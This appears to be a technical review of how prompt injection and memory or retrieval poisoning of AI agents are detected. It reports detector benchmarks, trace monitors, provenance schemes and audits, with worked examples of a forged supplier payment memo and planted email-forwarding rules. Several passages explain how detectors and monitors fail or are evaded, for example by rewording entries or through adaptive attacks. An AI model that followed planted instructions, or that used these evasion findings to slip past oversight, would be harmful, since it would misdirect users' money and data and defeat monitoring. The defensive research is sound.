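| Attack | AUROC | Recall at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.91 | 40% |
| InjecMEM | 0.82 | 20% |
| AgentPoison | 0.87 | 0% |

MEMSAD raised no false alarms, and its actual false-alarm rate is probably below 0.4%. The last row shows how a detector can have a good AUROC and catch nothing. Suppose clean entries have an average score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.40. If the clean scores were normally distributed, poisoned entries that all scored 0.36 would rank above about 88% of clean entries, but none would reach the threshold.

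AgentPoison relies on a trigger phrase that later appears in a user's query. Calibrating MEMSAD for queries with the trigger raised its recall to 100%, but a defender would not normally know the phrase in advance. For MINJA, recall ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the calibration and the number of planted entries.

The paper proves that any small continuous change to an entry's embedding that lowers its highest similarity to past queries also makes the entry harder to retrieve for the closest query. But an attacker changes words, and an embedding model may treat two wordings as almost identical. Reworded entries evaded MEMSAD 80% to 100% of the time and remained just as easy to retrieve. An extended version that also examines spelling patterns caught 40% of the reworded InjecMEM entries, while the original caught none.

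MEMSAD relies on clean memories resembling past queries less than poisoned ones do. But an agent stores memories so that it can use them later, and a useful note about a supplier's bank account would closely match questions about that account. Gowda's synthetic entries covered many subjects, but if a company's agent handled little except supplier payments, its clean entries would all score high, and a poisoned one might not stand out.

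### Classifiers that read the text

The simplest detectors to install are small classifiers that read each document or tool result and estimate whether it contains an injected instruction. They need no access to the main model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) tested fifteen of them on the kind of text an agent actually receives.

To obtain clean examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any language model or attack. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 customer-service tasks in τ-bench. Liu then inserted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. For comparison, the study used BIPIA, an older benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

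False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 79% on AgentDojo and from 0% to 93% on τ-bench. The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold on clean AgentDojo outputs. The last three show recall when the threshold is set to give a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Clean tasks stopped | Recall: AgentDojo | Recall: τ-bench | Recall: BIPIA |
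|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 79% | 98% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |

A task stops if the detector flags any of its outputs, and AgentDojo tasks have an average of 3.5 outputs. If each output had an independent 30% chance of a false alarm, about 71% of tasks would stop, close to the 69% that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2. Many of the false alarms had no visible cause in the wording. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

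Performance on ordinary prose did not predict these errors. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30% of AgentDojo outputs. The format of the outputs contributed to the errors. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 7% on a related test set, with almost no change in recall at the default threshold.

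Training data helps to explain why PIGuard did well on BIPIA and badly on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA and on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later inserted into τ-bench, but those instructions appeared as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool outputs containing those 53 instructions and 56% of those containing the other nine, so having seen an instruction before did not help when the surrounding text was different. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions.

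A company can measure a classifier's false positives on its own agent's outputs before installing it, and this measurement is more dependable than the one for recall. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too, but their ranking by recall changed considerably. The recall figures are also upper limits, because Liu tested no adaptive attacks. All the attacks were instructions, so even a classifier that caught them all could miss the forged supplier memo.

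## Experiments on the action logs of agents

A planted instruction does most of its harm when an agent acts on it. To forward bank statements to a stranger, for example, an agent has to call an email tool, and agent software can log that call. Researchers have therefore built detectors that check an agent's log for signs that someone other than the user is directing the agent. These detectors need the log of only one run, whereas MELON runs the agent a second time.

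### From a trace to a score

In their October 2026 evaluation, Abbasi and colleagues compared several ways of turning a trace into a single score. Suppose an agent has to pay the supplier, so it searches the company's files, reads the forged memo and sends the money. The main methods would use different parts of this trace:

| Method | What it reads | What it would see here |
|---|---|---|
| Tool counts | How often the agent called each tool | One search, one read, one payment |
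| Behavioural features | Number of steps, variety of tools, share of calls that send or change something | Three steps with three tools, one of which sends money |
| Sequence model | Tool names in order | Search, read, pay |
| Step embeddings | The text of every call and result | The same steps, with the memo and the account number |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's request and the calls, without their results | A request to pay the supplier, then a payment |

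If the supplier really had changed banks, the first three methods would receive the same data. The other two would receive a different account number, but could not determine which number was genuine.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall security tools, asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The other methods have to be trained on labelled traces, which Abbasi and colleagues took from *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces about email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. It includes 4,000 ordinary traces and 5,536 in which the agent follows a hidden instruction and takes at least one action for the attacker. In another 1,500, the agent reads the hidden instruction but refuses to follow it. The remaining 1,500 show legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as paying a genuine invoice or forwarding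 a report to the company's own audit address.

### Rare attacks and suspicious-looking work

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations and found several gaps. Attacks made up a high share of the test data (16% to 86%). Only four evaluations reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. Six did not test on data from a second source, and only one tested adaptive attacks.

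They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data and calculated what the precision would be if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural features | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% |
| Behavioural features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
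| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Words in the trace | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% |

A security team that used the second detector on 1,000 sessions would receive 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real. That is 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even though the detector's AUROC looks respectable. If only one session in a thousand contained an attack, the detector's precision would fall to 0.4%.

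Precision also depended on the mix of clean traces. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary clean traces but 39% of legitimate traces that looked suspicious, which made up 27% of the clean test cases. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the clean traces were ordinary and 3.9% if they all looked suspicious. The lower figure may be the better guide for an agent that pays invoices all day, since its legitimate actions may often look suspicious.

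The detector also flagged 22% of the failed attacks, which the evaluation scored separately. A security team might welcome those alerts, because the planted text is still in the mailbox or corpus and another agent may read it.

### New tools and new benchmarks

Companies regularly give their agents new tools. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a random share of the tools in the test traces. When every tool was known, the sequence model had the highest AUROC (0.936) and the behavioural features alone had the lowest (0.830). The order began to reverse when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. When no tools were familiar, the behavioural features still scored 0.830 because they don't use tool names. The detector that also used tool counts fell to 0.787, and the sequence model fell to 0.674.

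The reversal came from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. The sequence model has a special entry for unknown tools, but its training data contained only known tools, so training never gave that entry a useful value. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. When the researchers replaced 20% of the tool names with the unknown entry during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.794 when all the tools were new.

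A change of subject can also make a threshold unreliable, even when the detector has no untrained inputs. When the researchers tested the step-embedding detector on a kind of work left out of its training, it still ranked traces well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. But at the old threshold, its recall fell to 35% on banking traces and 62% on email traces, and its false-positive rate on web tasks rose from 0.1% to 11%. A company would therefore have to check the threshold on its own agents' traces before relying on the alerts.

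These detectors can also fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Changing one quantity that the attacker controls cut the recall of the detector that uses tool counts from 77.1% to 3.3%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the altered attacks would still succeed against the agent.

The detectors failed most seriously when they were trained on AgentDrift and tested on 2,294 recorded AgentDojo runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 clean ones. Every trained detector had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the clean runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. When the same kinds of detector were trained on other AgentDojo tasks instead, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.996, so the AgentDojo runs do contain a signal that most of the methods can detect.

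The word-based detector helps explain the failure. The language model that wrote AgentDrift used a different template for each category of trace. The word "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the clean ones. A detector could score well on either benchmark by learning how the data was produced. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of success, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

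### Judging whether an action serves the request

AlignmentCheck worked on both benchmarks without training on either. Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's published prompt with two language models and applied Meta's rule, which flags a trace if the model flags any of its steps.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
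| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo the two models ranked traces almost equally well, but the stronger one produced far fewer false positives. Its precision on AgentDojo could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift the stronger model had the higher false-positive rate, so using a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the base-rate problem. Llama may have had an advantage on AgentDrift, because a version of the same model wrote those traces. The AgentDojo results may overstate how well the prompt works, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

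AlignmentCheck doesn't read tool results, so a hidden instruction in them can't by itself trigger a false alarm. It flagged 21% of AgentDojo's 4,987 failed attacks with Llama and 6% with Claude, while a word-based detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 31%.

Because AlignmentCheck ignores tool results, it can miss a false fact planted in them. In the supplier example, the user has asked for a payment and the agent makes one, so AlignmentCheck would probably approve it. Its input includes neither the memo nor the contract and old invoices that would contradict the memo.

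### When reading memory leaves a record

A memory planted in one session may cause harm in a later one, when the original document is no longer present. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines when the later session's log would show that the agent had used a memory. In the basic attack, a planted document causes the agent to store a rule about where to send certain emails. When a user later asks for an ordinary email, the agent reads the rule and sends the email to the attacker's address.

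If the address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only by calling a logged tool, the agent must read the address before it can send data there. Every successful attack must therefore leave a read followed by a send in the log. Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks on four models. The attacks covered two ways of searching memory and two ways of leaking data (email and document sharing).

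The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the experiments mainly check that the test systems satisfied them. The 289 attacks came from only 87 scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. When Leong counted scenarios instead of attacks, none of the preregistered tests was large enough to rule out an exception rate of 10%.

In many systems, the software around the agent, called the framework, searches the memory store for entries similar to the user's message and inserts them into the prompt. The agent makes no tool call, so a log of tool calls doesn't record the read. Leong compared this design with one in which the agent has to call a memory tool, using GPT-4.1 and a classifier that had learned the read-before-send pattern. The classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent had to call the tool, and none of the 57 when the framework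 inserted the memory.

In a later experiment, the prompt always contained the rule, and only the contents of the memory store varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved the rule in all 108 trials where the store held it and in none of the 108 trials where it didn't, and GPT-4.1 gave the same result. The pattern had disappeared in the earlier tests because the memory tool had no copy of the rule to return. This disproved Leong's earlier explanation that agents with the rule in their prompt were choosing not to look it up.

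An attack may leave other evidence in the log even when no read is logged. If the agent saves the planted rule with a logged tool and sends the email in the same session, the save appears in the log before the send. A detector without the read features caught 24 of 28 such attacks. But this pattern also appeared in 67% of benign sessions, and it was absent from all 53 attacks in which neither the save nor the read was logged.

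Logging the framework's own retrievals removes the blind spot. According to Leong, common logging standards already define retrieval and memory operations as separate types of record. An operator may still have to turn on the recording of their contents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for logs of AI software, makes the text of prompts and responses an opt-in field, with a warning that it probably contains sensitive information. The format is still under development.

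Without that text, a log can show that a read came before a send but not that the agent used what it had read. In 12 of 40 successful attacks with silent delivery, the agent also looked up unrelated harmless facts before sending the email, so those sessions matched the pattern even though the logged reads had nothing to do with the attack. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, provides more useful records for this purpose because its tracing interface links memory writes and the resulting changes to the memories that later reach the model.

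### The same pattern in honest work

An agent doing a benign task may also read a memory before it sends an email. Leong measured how often this happens in 4,160 benign sessions with 13 models. The memories held harmless facts such as meeting times and project deadlines, and the task was to send a status email to the team. The classifier flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which reading memory was optional and 57.6% of those in which it was mandatory. It flagged exactly those sessions in which the agent read a memory before sending an email.

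With a recall of 98% and a 1% base rate, 3.85% of alerts would be real at the lower false-positive rate, or about 25 false alerts for each true one. At the higher rate, 1.7% of alerts would be real.

Rates for individual models varied widely around these averages. Models that habitually checked memory before acting had false-positive rates of 76% to 100%, while those that sent the email without checking had a rate of zero. Whether a model checked also depended on the memory tool. GPT-4.1 never read memory before sending when it had to request a memory by its exact name, but did so in 82.5% of benign sessions when it could search by meaning. A company that upgraded its memory search could therefore see false alarms rise sharply even if it kept the same model and detector.

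The classifier had scored much higher in its original test, with an AUROC of 0.99, but that test compared successful attacks with failed ones and included no benign sessions. Its 2,520 sessions also had only 22 distinct combinations of features, and almost every test session had an exact match in the training data. A table that stored the most common label for each combination did just as well as the classifier.

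In an earlier version of the paper, Leong recommended using the detector as a first filter, followed by a check on whether the recipient was outside the company. That check had seemed perfect because all the benign emails in the test went to colleagues. Leong then gave agents 200 legitimate tasks that required an email to a client, supplier or auditor, and the agents completed 129. The two checks together flagged 58 of those 129 emails (45%), and Leong withdrew the recommendation. A filter that also examined the email's purpose or content might do better, but Leong didn't test one.

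### Checking each call against a plan

A detector that knows what the user's task requires can work without learning what attacks look like. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), a language model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools before the agent reads any outside text. The plan lists the tools the task should need, any arguments the request determines and any order the calls must follow. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan in a few millionths of a second. In one test, a user asked who was invited to an event, and the event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker. The plan included only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocked the email.

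Shavit tested the audit on recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the audit would have allowed its first harmful call. The audit blocks calls to unplanned tools and calls made out of order, but only flags unexpected arguments for review.

| Checks | Successful attacks | Clean tasks flagged or blocked | Clean tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | – | – |
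| List of tools | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Tools and arguments, with lookups of the user's own data exempt | 4% | 25% | 9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2% | 40% | 31% |

Exempting the lookups didn't increase the number of successful attacks, because reading the user's own files does no harm until the agent sends or changes something. Shavit then gave the remaining flagged calls to a reasoning model that could see the request and the earlier calls but no tool results. With the exemption in place and no check on order, the model cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

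The plan would not stop the payment to the fraudster, because its author is told to leave an argument unrestricted if the agent must look up its value, and the agent must look up the supplier's account number. In the experiments, 61% of the plans' steps had no restrictions on their arguments.

Shavit also tested whether the audit could detect slower changes in behaviour. AgentDojo tasks contain only a few calls each, so Shavit joined 20 to 30 of them into sessions of about 51 calls and gave each of 12 simulated users a typical mixture of tasks. In some sessions another user took over abruptly, in others the tasks drifted gradually towards another user's mixture, and in others the agent followed injected instructions. Two behavioural detectors compared recent tool use, arguments and timing with a baseline from either the current session or the user's earlier ones. The table gives recall at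 a false-positive rate of 5%, where random guessing would also have a recall of 5%.

| Detector | Takeover | Gradual drift | Injected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the plan | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Baseline from the current session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Baseline from earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

The plan check was useless against drift because each new request produced a new plan, and the agent's calls matched that plan. The behavioural detectors did better but missed at least 85% of the drifting calls. If 2% of calls came from drift, only about 6% of the better detector's alerts would be correct.

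This drift occurred in users' requests within single sessions, so it is only indirect evidence about a planted memory that changes an agent's behaviour over several weeks. Such a memory could be harder to detect if some of the baseline sessions were already poisoned.

### Automatic blocking and later review

The effect of a false positive depends on whether an alert stops the agent or sends the session to an analyst. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, 200 of them hijacked, and AlignmentCheck performs as it did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo. It would flag about 177 hijacked sessions and 372 clean ones. If alerts stopped the agent, 372 legitimate tasks would fail. If alerts went to an analyst, the analyst would read 549 sessions and find 177 attacks, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 11.

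With the false-positive rate from AgentDrift, the analyst would have to read more than 3,200 sessions to find about as many attacks. This would be only 2.7 times better than random sampling. How much triage helps therefore depends on how well the monitor suits the company's own work.

Reviewing logs later can't recover money that the agent has already sent. Abbasi and colleagues scored only finished sessions, so their recall figures count attacks discovered after the session ended. Preventing an attack requires deciding whether to allow each call before it runs, as in Shavit's audit, and a wrong decision can interrupt legitimate work. Requiring confirmation only for consequential calls, such as payments to a new account, would limit these interruptions.

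Shavit's figures also come from an agent that was easier to hijack than newer ones. They were calculated by replaying old logs, on the assumption that the agent wouldn't find a way around a block. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2 and no defence, none of 20 attacks succeeded, so an audit would have had no attacks to prevent. For agents that resist most attacks, an audit would have less benefit to set against the clean tasks it blocks.

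### Reconstructing an attack

False alarms matter less once someone has noticed a harmful action, because the investigator already knows which session to examine. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the suspicious tool call and works backwards to the nearest user request. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each call to the material that prompted it, and checks whether the call's action, target and conditions fit the request. The calls that don't fit lead back to the web page or email where the harmful instruction entered.

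In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. A hidden instruction on the download page leads the agent to add the attacker's access key to the account and later clear its working memory. The two actions share no data, so a method that tracks only the data passed between calls can't connect them. An investigator who looked only at the cleared memory could miss the key, which would still give the attacker access.

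Yao and colleagues tested the method on logs of successful attacks mixed with 1,800 normal requests. It identified the point of entry in 94% of cases, and 94% of the calls in its reconstructed attacks were part of the actual attack. The method requires logs that the attacker can't alter and that include the agent's reasoning and the tool results. The search stops at the nearest user request. If the harmful instruction came from a memory planted in an earlier session, the search could at best find the memory, and the investigator would need separate records to learn who wrote it.

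A text search may be enough to trace a false fact. If the log contains full tool results, searching it for the fraudster's account number would find the memo. If several documents contained the number, the search would list them all but not show which one the agent had relied on.

A language model used to read an agent's logs can also name the correct source without having the evidence to identify it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models 64 cases from simulated banking tasks in which an agent had cited its sources with short labels such as "in-3". The models had to find the earlier records that contained a particular value and say which of these the agent had cited. Claude Sonnet found the right records in all 64 cases. When the researchers withheld the table that linked labels to records, 28 cases could not be answered from the evidence,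 but Sonnet still named a source in 26 of them. It guessed correctly in 22 of those 26, so a test that checked only the answers would not have shown that these findings were unsupported. Supplying the table increased the number of properly supported findings for both models.

Records of an agent's memory need similar care, because the agent may have changed its notes since the incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends keeping a version number for each outside data source, or a full copy if the source has no versions or the agent can write to it.

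Even a complete record may not let an investigator prove what caused an action. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that identified the randomness of model decisions as a basic limit on reconstruction. Yun and colleagues encountered this limit when they reran one harmful session twice with the suspected source and twice without it. The harmful action didn't recur in any of the four runs, so the comparison could not show whether the source had caused it.

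## Audits of retrieval sources and stored memories

An audit examines a document or memory itself, rather than the trace of what an agent did with it. Auditors check who wrote it, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. They can check material before it enters a corpus or memory store, or they can start from a wrong answer and work backwards to its source. Checking in advance is harder because auditors don't yet know which question the attacker is targeting.

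### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, so a company can record each document's hash when someone approves it and compare it with the hashes of later versions. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, released in June 2026, applies this kind of check to agent memory.

In the supplier example, a hash would expose a changed account number in the contract, an edit that leaves no unusual wording for a text detector to find. It would not expose the forged memo, which is a new file with no baseline. An honest amendment to the contract would also change the hash, so someone would still have to review each change. And if the fraudster had edited the contract before the company recorded its hash, the contract with the false number would match the baseline.

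With digital signatures, each person, agent or tool signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed an entry and that nobody has altered it. A memo from a fraudster without a registered key would fail this check. But if an employee received the memo by email and filed it in good faith under their own key, the signature would be valid, and it would prove that the employee filed the memo but not that the supplier had changed banks.

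An agent can also sign a false memory. Suppose the assistant reads the memo, stores a note with the new account number, and signs the note with its own key, as it does all its memories. In a later session, the memo may no longer be in the context, and the note will look like any genuine memory.

### Recording where a memory came from

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, address this problem by recording each memory's ancestry as well as its author. When an agent writes a memory, the software lists the documents and memories that were in the context as its possible parents. It gives each parent a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. Every entry also has a risk level, from 0 for trusted material to 3 for external material, and a new entry inherits its level from its parents:

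risk of entry = highest risk among parents with a weight above τ

If the memo has a risk of 3 and a weight of 0.9, and the threshold τ is 0.3, the agent's note also gets a risk of 3. The agent can still use the note to answer a harmless question, but the software blocks a payment that relies on it.

This protection depends on how the company labels the memo. If the company treats everything in its files as trusted, the memo and the note will both have a risk of 0 and the payment will go through. If it treats supplier correspondence as external, the software will also block payments based on a genuine notice of new bank details. The ancestry shows which source the number came from, but someone still has to decide whether that source can authorise a payment.

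Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack with a scripted agent. Signatures alone stopped entries from an unregistered writer, but not planted entries signed with the agent's key or falsehoods that the agent had summarised from an external document. Signatures and ancestry together stopped all three. Because the script fixed the agent's behaviour, these results confirm that the mechanism works as designed but are little evidence of how often it would work in practice.

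They also ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo on a live model that they had deliberately made easy to hijack. All six succeeded both when there was no defence and when signatures were the only defence, and none succeeded with the ancestry check. With only six cases, the true success rate against the ancestry check could be as high as 39%.

When the harmful calls were refused, the agent completed only two of the six user tasks, the same number as without a defence. It completed four when the software replaced the attacker's account number or amount with a value from a trusted bill. The test used the benchmark's correct bill details as the trusted source, but a company would need its own, such as its supplier register.

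Checking the origin of each argument also lets a system complete more tasks than treating the whole context as contaminated. In 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the system completed none under a rule that refused any sensitive action in such a context, and nine under a rule that checked each argument separately. The second rule also blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. Verifying and labelling eight retrieved memories took less than a millisecond.

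The ancestry record becomes less reliable when agents summarise their own summaries. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gave the first link a weight of 0.9 and multiplied the weight by 0.7 for each further link. The fifth link's weight is about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴), which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the entry loses its external label and the software treats it as trusted by default. The same happens if the software fails to record a parent. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories without recorded parents, but it also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, in which the user had stored the instruction directly.

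Counting everything in the context as a full parent avoids fading weights. However, it would also label a correct note about the contract as external if an unrelated web page was in the context when the agent wrote it.

### Source weights and quarantine

A system can also consider the source when it decides whether to store a memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built a defence called AM-Sentry for assistants that handle email and calendars. A language model scores each candidate memory, and ordinary code combines the scores. The intermediate of its three policies uses these formulas:

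usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The origin value is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. The type value is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The policy stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6.

An instruction from an untrusted sender has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. If the same sender supplies a new account number, which the model classes as contact information, the vulnerability is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Even with a reliability of zero, an essential account number has a usefulness of 0.6, so the policy stores it. Even the lowest possible origin score would not make the policy reject a plain fact as vulnerable.

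The results fit this calculation. Torres and colleagues sent agents emails and invitations containing polite requests or false information, such as a notice that a colleague's address had changed. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least 70% of the planted memories passed the intermediate policy.

The strictest policy worked much better. It uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any entry that the model rates as likely to cause harmful behaviour. A second model then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of planted memories with three of the four models tested, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B.

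AM-Sentry can also screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. Without a defence, the attacks changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. With the strictest policy and the retrieval screen, the average rate was below 12% for three models and 20% for Llama. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

They measured how much the defences reduced the agent's usefulness over a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. With the memory system they examined most closely, the screen and the strictest policy typically reduced the similarity between the agent's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity fell further in some other memory systems, especially with Llama. These scores do not measure how many clean memories the policies rejected, and a rejected memory might matter only months later.

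A notice of new bank details could redirect payments whether it is genuine or forged, so both kinds can fail the strict checklist. Quarantine is more useful here because it keeps the entry but prevents the agent from acting on it until someone confirms it. If 100 suppliers change banks each year, an employee would have to confirm about two changes a week. Most companies could quarantine new payment details, but would find it impractical to quarantine every new document.

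### How well injection detectors cover memory

Some companies may already screen incoming text for prompt injections and expect this to protect memory too. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences on their memory-poisoning benchmark. The table shows how the defences performed without retraining, with precision calculated for a base rate of 1%.

| Defence | Recall: recognisable wording | Recall: ordinary wording | Recall: all attacks | False-positive rate | Precision |
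|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84% | 42.5% | 68% | 1.0% | 41% |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 38% | 0.3% | 54% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 52% | 45% | 1% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 23% | 53% | 0.4% |

The forged memo is an attack in ordinary wording, and even the best defence missed more than half of such attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its recall on them to 47%, but also raised its overall false-positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%, which would reduce its precision to about 8%. PIGuard's low false-positive rate also may not hold for other text, since Liu measured a rate of 30% for the same classifier on clean AgentDojo outputs.

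Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap with PromptArmor, which they ran on a GPT model. It detected 85% of payloads written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or false facts. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

Restricting what an agent may store can limit memory poisoning without any detector. In Dash and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw stored 8% of planted facts that resembled company policies, while HERMES stored 65%. Both agents used the same language model, but HERMES had a more permissive memory policy. OpenClaw also reads memory only when it calls a search tool, whereas HERMES loads its stored memories at the start of every session. Once planted, a memory influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% of the time in HERMES. But an agent that stores and reads less will also miss useful information.

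### Filtering documents at retrieval

If a corpus already contains millions of unsigned, unreviewed documents, the system can try to filter out poisoned ones as the retriever returns them, but this can also remove good evidence. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured both effects on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and NFCorpus, a set of medical questions.

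They planted five documents for one question at a time, so the planted documents made up only 0.10% of the SciFact corpus and 0.14% of NFCorpus. They measured retrieval quality with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. With a retriever that combined keyword and semantic search, the planted documents cut the SciFact score from 0.465 to 0.183 and the NFCorpus score from 0.267 to 0.160. A small neural embedding model scored higher on the clean SciFact corpus, but its score fell by a similar proportion, from 0.713 to 0.269.

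Each planted document repeated the question it targeted, so random errors in 0.1% of a corpus would not necessarily do similar damage. On SciFact, a single planted document always reached the top ten results. With five planted, at least one relevant document still appeared there for 55% of questions, compared with 66% before the attack. Sung and colleagues did not have a model answer the questions, so their results don't show how often the planted text would have misled one.

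They then tried rejecting documents that contained too many of the question's words, giving rarer words more weight. With a limit of 95%, the filter removed every planted document that repeated its whole question. On SciFact, this restored the score under attack to 0.440. On NFCorpus, the score under attack fell to 0.138, lower than without the filter. NFCorpus questions contain an average of only about two and a half searchable words, so many relevant documents probably contain them all.

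The filter was less effective against planted documents that contained only four of the question's words. The table shows how often these documents reached the top ten and how the filter affected the ranking score on a clean corpus.

| Reject documents with at least | SciFact: poison in top ten | SciFact: clean score | NFCorpus: poison in top ten | NFCorpus: clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0.465 | – | 0.267 |
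| 95% of the question's words | 78% | 0.440 | 22% | 0.134 |
| 40% of the question's words | 5% | 0.082 | 0.3% | 0.065 |

The stricter limit blocked nearly all the planted documents but made the search almost useless. Relevant documents and planted ones both tend to contain the question's words, so word overlap is a poor way to separate them. A document's provenance could help, but only if the company has recorded it.

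### From a wrong answer to a document

Poisoned text is much easier to find once someone has reported a wrong answer. The investigator knows the question and the false claim, and can ignore most of the corpus. Poisoned text is also much more common among the remaining candidates than in the whole corpus, so a larger share of a detector's alerts will be correct.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a system called RAGForensics for this task. It needs access to the corpus but not to the internals of the retriever or the model, and it works as follows:

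1. The retriever fetches the top K documents for the reported question.
2. A language model reads each document with the question and the wrong answer, and judges whether the document led to that answer.
3. The software sets aside the documents it labels as poisoned and runs the search again without them.
4. The process stops when the software has found K documents that it considers clean.

Suppose K is five and the five retrieved documents include the forged memo. The model labels the memo as poisoned and the other four as clean. The second search returns those four and one new document. If the new document is clean, the process stops. If it is another forgery that had ranked just below the original five and moved up when the memo was removed, the software removes it too and searches again.

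RAGForensics instructs the model to ignore its own knowledge and judge only whether the document supports the reported answer, so it can trace a false account number that no model could recognise as false. But this method relies on the report being right. If an employee wrongly reported the genuine number as an error, the contract and both invoices would support the reported answer, and the system could remove them. A genuine but outdated document would look the same as a forgery, so someone should check the document's provenance before accusing anyone.

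Wrong answers can also come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues report that RAGForensics can detect such cases, and that it remained effective against three existing attacks and two adaptive ones.

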